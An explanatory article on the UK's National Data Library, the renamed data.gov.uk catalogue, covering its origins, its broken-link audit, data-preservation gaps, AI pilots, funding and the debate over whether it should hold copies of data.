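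## The United Kingdom's National Data Library

The National Data Library is a British government website that helps people find data from public bodies. The Labour Party promised it in 2024, and ministers later linked it to AI. Until June 2026 the site, which dates from 2010, was called data.gov.uk, and it still uses that address. Its catalogue links to files and services on the websites of the departments, councils and agencies responsible for them. The library keeps no copies, so if a publisher takes a file down, people can no longer get it through the library.

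### From manifesto promise to renamed website

Labour's 2024 general election manifesto promised a National Data Library that would unite existing research programmes and help public services use data better. It was unclear what this meant in practice. In *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, O'Malley recalls asking people connected with the technology department for about two years without getting a clear answer. When an MP asked for the budget and timetable in July 2024, the minister's reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Research* (2024), listed aims such as easier access to public data and support for research.

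The library's link with AI became explicit in January 2025, when the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan called for high-value public datasets for AI. OECD's *UK National Data Library (NDL)* (2026) dates the library's announcement to that plan, although the manifesto came first.

The National Data Library launched in June 2026, although official pages give two launch dates a year apart. *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026), a government page about the library's outside advisers, gives June 2025, the month in which ministers announced more than £100 million for the programme, according to the UK government's *Platforms to share and use data*. The advisers started work on the library's design only in September 2025. In January 2026, *National Data Library* (2026), an update from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), described a programme that had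 just finished its research phase. The website took its new name in early June 2026, and Wray, in *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*, reported the launch on 11 June.

The government's press release, *Faster support for children to get school ready*, presents the conversion of data.gov.uk as fulfilling the manifesto promise. This overstates the result, because the site does not bring research programmes together. Ian Murray, the digital minister at the time, made a smaller claim when O'Malley interviewed him, calling the library "essentially the top skin for what we've already got". Murray wanted to repair the existing site first, then add datasets and a way to search across them, and later offer companies data to build on, charging for some of it. He had no rule yet for deciding which data would be free.

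### Which library functions it has

The site has three parts. The directory is the old data.gov.uk catalogue, in which public bodies list their own data. The new collections are pages by the library's staff about widely used datasets, grouped by themes such as transport and the environment. The manual gathers guidance for public servants who work with data.

| What a library does | What the National Data Library does |
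|---|---|
| Catalogues material | Lists more than 46,000 datasets, most of them copied automatically from other sites' listings |
| Selects material | Has more than 80 collection pages on datasets in high demand |
| Helps its users | Explains what each selected dataset covers and how to get it |
| Acquires material | Nothing; publishers decide what to release |
| Keeps copies | Nothing; the files stay with their publishers |
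| Controls access to sensitive material | Nothing; it lists open data and refers users to the publisher where a licence is needed |

In its October roadmap, the National Data Library (2026) deliberately leaves storing data and requiring departments to publish it outside the scope of its current work. Legal deposit, by contrast, requires publishers to deliver their works and libraries to preserve them.

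O'Malley thinks the word "library" fits best where staff choose the most important datasets, as a librarian chooses which books to stock. The old site left every decision to the publishers, and Data in government's *What's changing on data.gov.uk and why* (2026) reports that many entries came from organisations that no longer existed. A librarian acquires a copy of each chosen book, but the National Data Library can choose a dataset and describe it well without acquiring a copy, so it can still lose the dataset.

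### The broken links

The site had several times more broken links than the count O'Malley heard, which put the number as high as 8,000. *The National Data Library* (Lanman and Panayotova, 2026) reports that the library's team ran automated tests on 250,260 links from 51,203 datasets in June 2026 and found 89,217 possible errors.

| Test result | Links | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Probably broken: page not found, page withdrawn or server unreachable | 45,681 | 18% |
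| Possibly broken: access refused, no reply in time or a server error | 43,536 | 17% |
| No error | 161,043 | 64% |

The team investigated the doubtful group further because some websites block automated requests but open normally for a person. It retested links with software that operates a real browser, checked some by hand and wrote to the publishers. Some publishers sent new addresses, while others confirmed that the data had gone.

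By November the team had removed 60,818 links, and the broken share had fallen from over 30% to about 7%. Even if every removed link was among the 89,217 suspects, removal alone would have left about 15% with possible errors, so the rest of the improvement must have come from repairs, links that worked after all and new links. Still, most of the clean-up consisted of deleting references to missing data, which makes the catalogue more accurate but does not restore the data.

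Lanman and Panayotova attribute the losses to councils and NHS trusts that merged or closed and took their websites offline, commercial hosting companies that shut down, and some publishers that moved their data without updating the old link. Only the moved data still exists somewhere, and users may not be able to find it. Ordinary web pages disappear in much the same way, but these publishers were public bodies using a national service meant to make their data findable.

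### What a researcher loses

Suppose a 2018 study estimates rural bus use from a spreadsheet on a district council's website. The council later merges with its neighbours and its site closes. Nobody can now rerun the calculation or check whether the researcher misread a column. If the notes on how the council counted passengers were on the same site, they are lost too. The new council may publish its own figures, but for a larger area, so they cannot replace the old ones.

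The old data.gov.uk kept links to removed datasets as a historical record. The team dropped this policy because dead links were by far the biggest problem users reported, and because The National Archives, the government's official archive, already keeps copies of government websites. This was the right decision for most visitors, but it makes old citations harder to trace, because a dead link recorded the address needed to look up a copy in a web archive. The new search also hides datasets with no links by default, so an entry that loses its last link disappears from the results unless the user changes a filter. The team could have avoided this by moving dead links to a separate historical page or pointing them to archived copies.

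The National Archives' UK Government Web Archive is free to read online and holds many older versions of government websites. But Lanman and Panayotova acknowledge that publishers did not always archive files before removing them. A crawler also captures only the versions that are online when it visits, so it may miss several editions of a table that changes every month. Data that users get by querying a database is even harder to archive, since there may be no file for a crawler to copy. The National Data Library plans to build more of these query services because its users ask for them.

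The deposit libraries' UK Web Archive may hold some of the missing council sites, but only visitors to a reading room can view them. A researcher who wants to analyse a dataset by computer may therefore be unable to do so even if an archive has preserved it.

### Use by researchers and AI developers

In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many datasets the library had made available to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and how long they typically waited for access. The minister Stephanie Peacock gave no figure for either group in her answer, published in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026). She said that anyone can use the library and that most datasets need no approval. For the few that need a licence, the library directs users to the publisher, and the government does not track what happens after that.

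Open access without registration spares users the signed agreements that ClueWeb requires, but it also means that ministers cannot show whether the library has helped AI research. The 46,000 listings that Peacock cited do not measure progress either, since the June test covered 51,203 datasets on the same site. The clean-up may explain the difference.

The government's AI work is mostly in separate pilots. One of five "kickstarter" projects that DSIT announced in January 2026 explores how to prepare legal data from The National Archives so that AI systems can give small businesses legal guidance. Another explores how to prepare Met Office weather data for AI. *Data maturity* (2026), a post by the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the National Data Library, describes related work with The National Archives, where early evidence suggested that AI systems gave much better outputs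 when they used MCP, a standard way for them to query outside sources.

A catalogue works fairly well for an assistant that answers questions about today's employment law, because the assistant needs the current text and the publisher is the best place to get it. Training and testing can also require earlier versions. If an evaluator writes a question about average council tax in 2025 and the publisher later corrects the table, the evaluator needs the earlier version to explain why the answer changed. Somebody therefore has to keep copies of the files the catalogue lists, as with the images that LAION links to.

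### Advisers, departments and money

The Expert Advisory Group had 11 members from industry, universities and civil society, including Ben Goldacre, who directs a health data institute at Oxford. It could challenge the government's plans but could not make decisions. It ran for a year and ended in September 2026, three months after the launch. The government says it still draws on outside advisers but does not name them.

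By then the library had also changed departments, because on 22 July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved GDS to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Responsibility for AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). This separates the library from the officials most likely to want data for AI, but puts it in the department that sponsors the British Library, which could make cooperation on preservation easier.

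The list of public bodies that DCMS (2026) sent to a Commons committee includes the British Library and The National Archives. The National Data Library is not on the list because it is a service within GDS and not a separate body. Ministers can therefore reorganise or close it much more easily than an institution that Parliament has established.

The library had £9.6 million for the financial year 2025-26, according to Parallel Parliament's *Research* (2025). The later sum of more than £100 million covers the whole spending review period, and DSIT's January update does not divide it between the website and the pilots. O'Malley reasonably takes the larger sum as a sign that ministers want more than an improved website. For comparison, The National Archives has £46.2 million for running costs and £6.0 million for investment to cover all its work in 2026-27, according to Beyond the Vote's *The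 National Archives Main Estimate 2026-27 memorandum* (2026).

Larger sums are going to projects that will provide access to data more directly. The Health Data Research Service has up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, to give researchers secure access to health records. DSIT has also promised a "British Library for the AI age", a data facility connected to the Isambard AI supercomputer. If the facility keeps its own copies of datasets, it will be more like a library than the National Data Library website is.

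### The case for a light catalogue

The government's first argument is speed. It already had a website, a list of publishers and many links, and could improve them step by step while asking users what helped. The team published more than 70 collection pages between February and August 2026. A new institution with its own law and computer systems would have taken years, though choosing a simple website also took most of two years.

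A catalogue is also cheaper, because departments already store and update their data and the library does not have to duplicate that work. If the library kept its own copies, disk space for spreadsheets would cost little, and the larger expense would be staff to check each version, record its source and keep old formats readable.

Murray made the privacy argument while defending plans for digital identity in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He said that departments were the best custodians of their own data and that one combined store would be less secure. The argument is strong for tax or medical records, but it hardly applies to the library's present contents, because copying a public table of traffic counts does not expose anyone.

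Listing only open data also avoids difficult questions about trust. In early 2025 Ipsos held ten focus groups and ten interviews for the government. Its *National Data Library Report* (2026) found that participants strongly wanted to know who could have which data and for what purpose. The government would have to answer those questions before the library handled personal records.

### The case for holdings and legal powers

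O'Malley mainly objects that the library cannot make other departments do anything. He argues that GDS was able to replace hundreds of government websites in the early 2010s because the prime minister let it approve or refuse digital spending across government. Murray preferred "carrot" to "stick" and expected departments to cooperate because better data would save them money. That may work where the department itself benefits, but it is less likely to when the department pays for something that benefits outside researchers, such as keeping old datasets online.

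The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* asks for legal, technical and governance structures that would let approved users work with linked datasets instead of relying on slow, one-off approvals. Like ministers, the think tank does not want to centralise the data. The kickstarters show why the legal structures matter. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence to Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026), ministers had to lay new regulations before Parliament so that public authorities and energy suppliers could share data to help households in fuel poverty. Being part of the library gave that project no power to share data. Specific regulations let Parliament examine each use of personal data, and a general power for the library would weaken that scrutiny.

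The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, told a Commons committee that the government should value the data under the library's "guardianship" for its long-term worth and fund it adequately. This comes closer to arguing that the library should hold copies of the data, since a guardian without copies cannot prevent a loss.

Keeping copies of open data would be easier than making departments publish data they would rather not release. Most open data is under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and republish it, so the library would not need a new copyright exception or have to pay rightsholders. It could start by saving a dated copy of each file in its collections whenever the publisher changes it. To make departments publish, the library would need authority over them, which only ministers or Parliament can grant.
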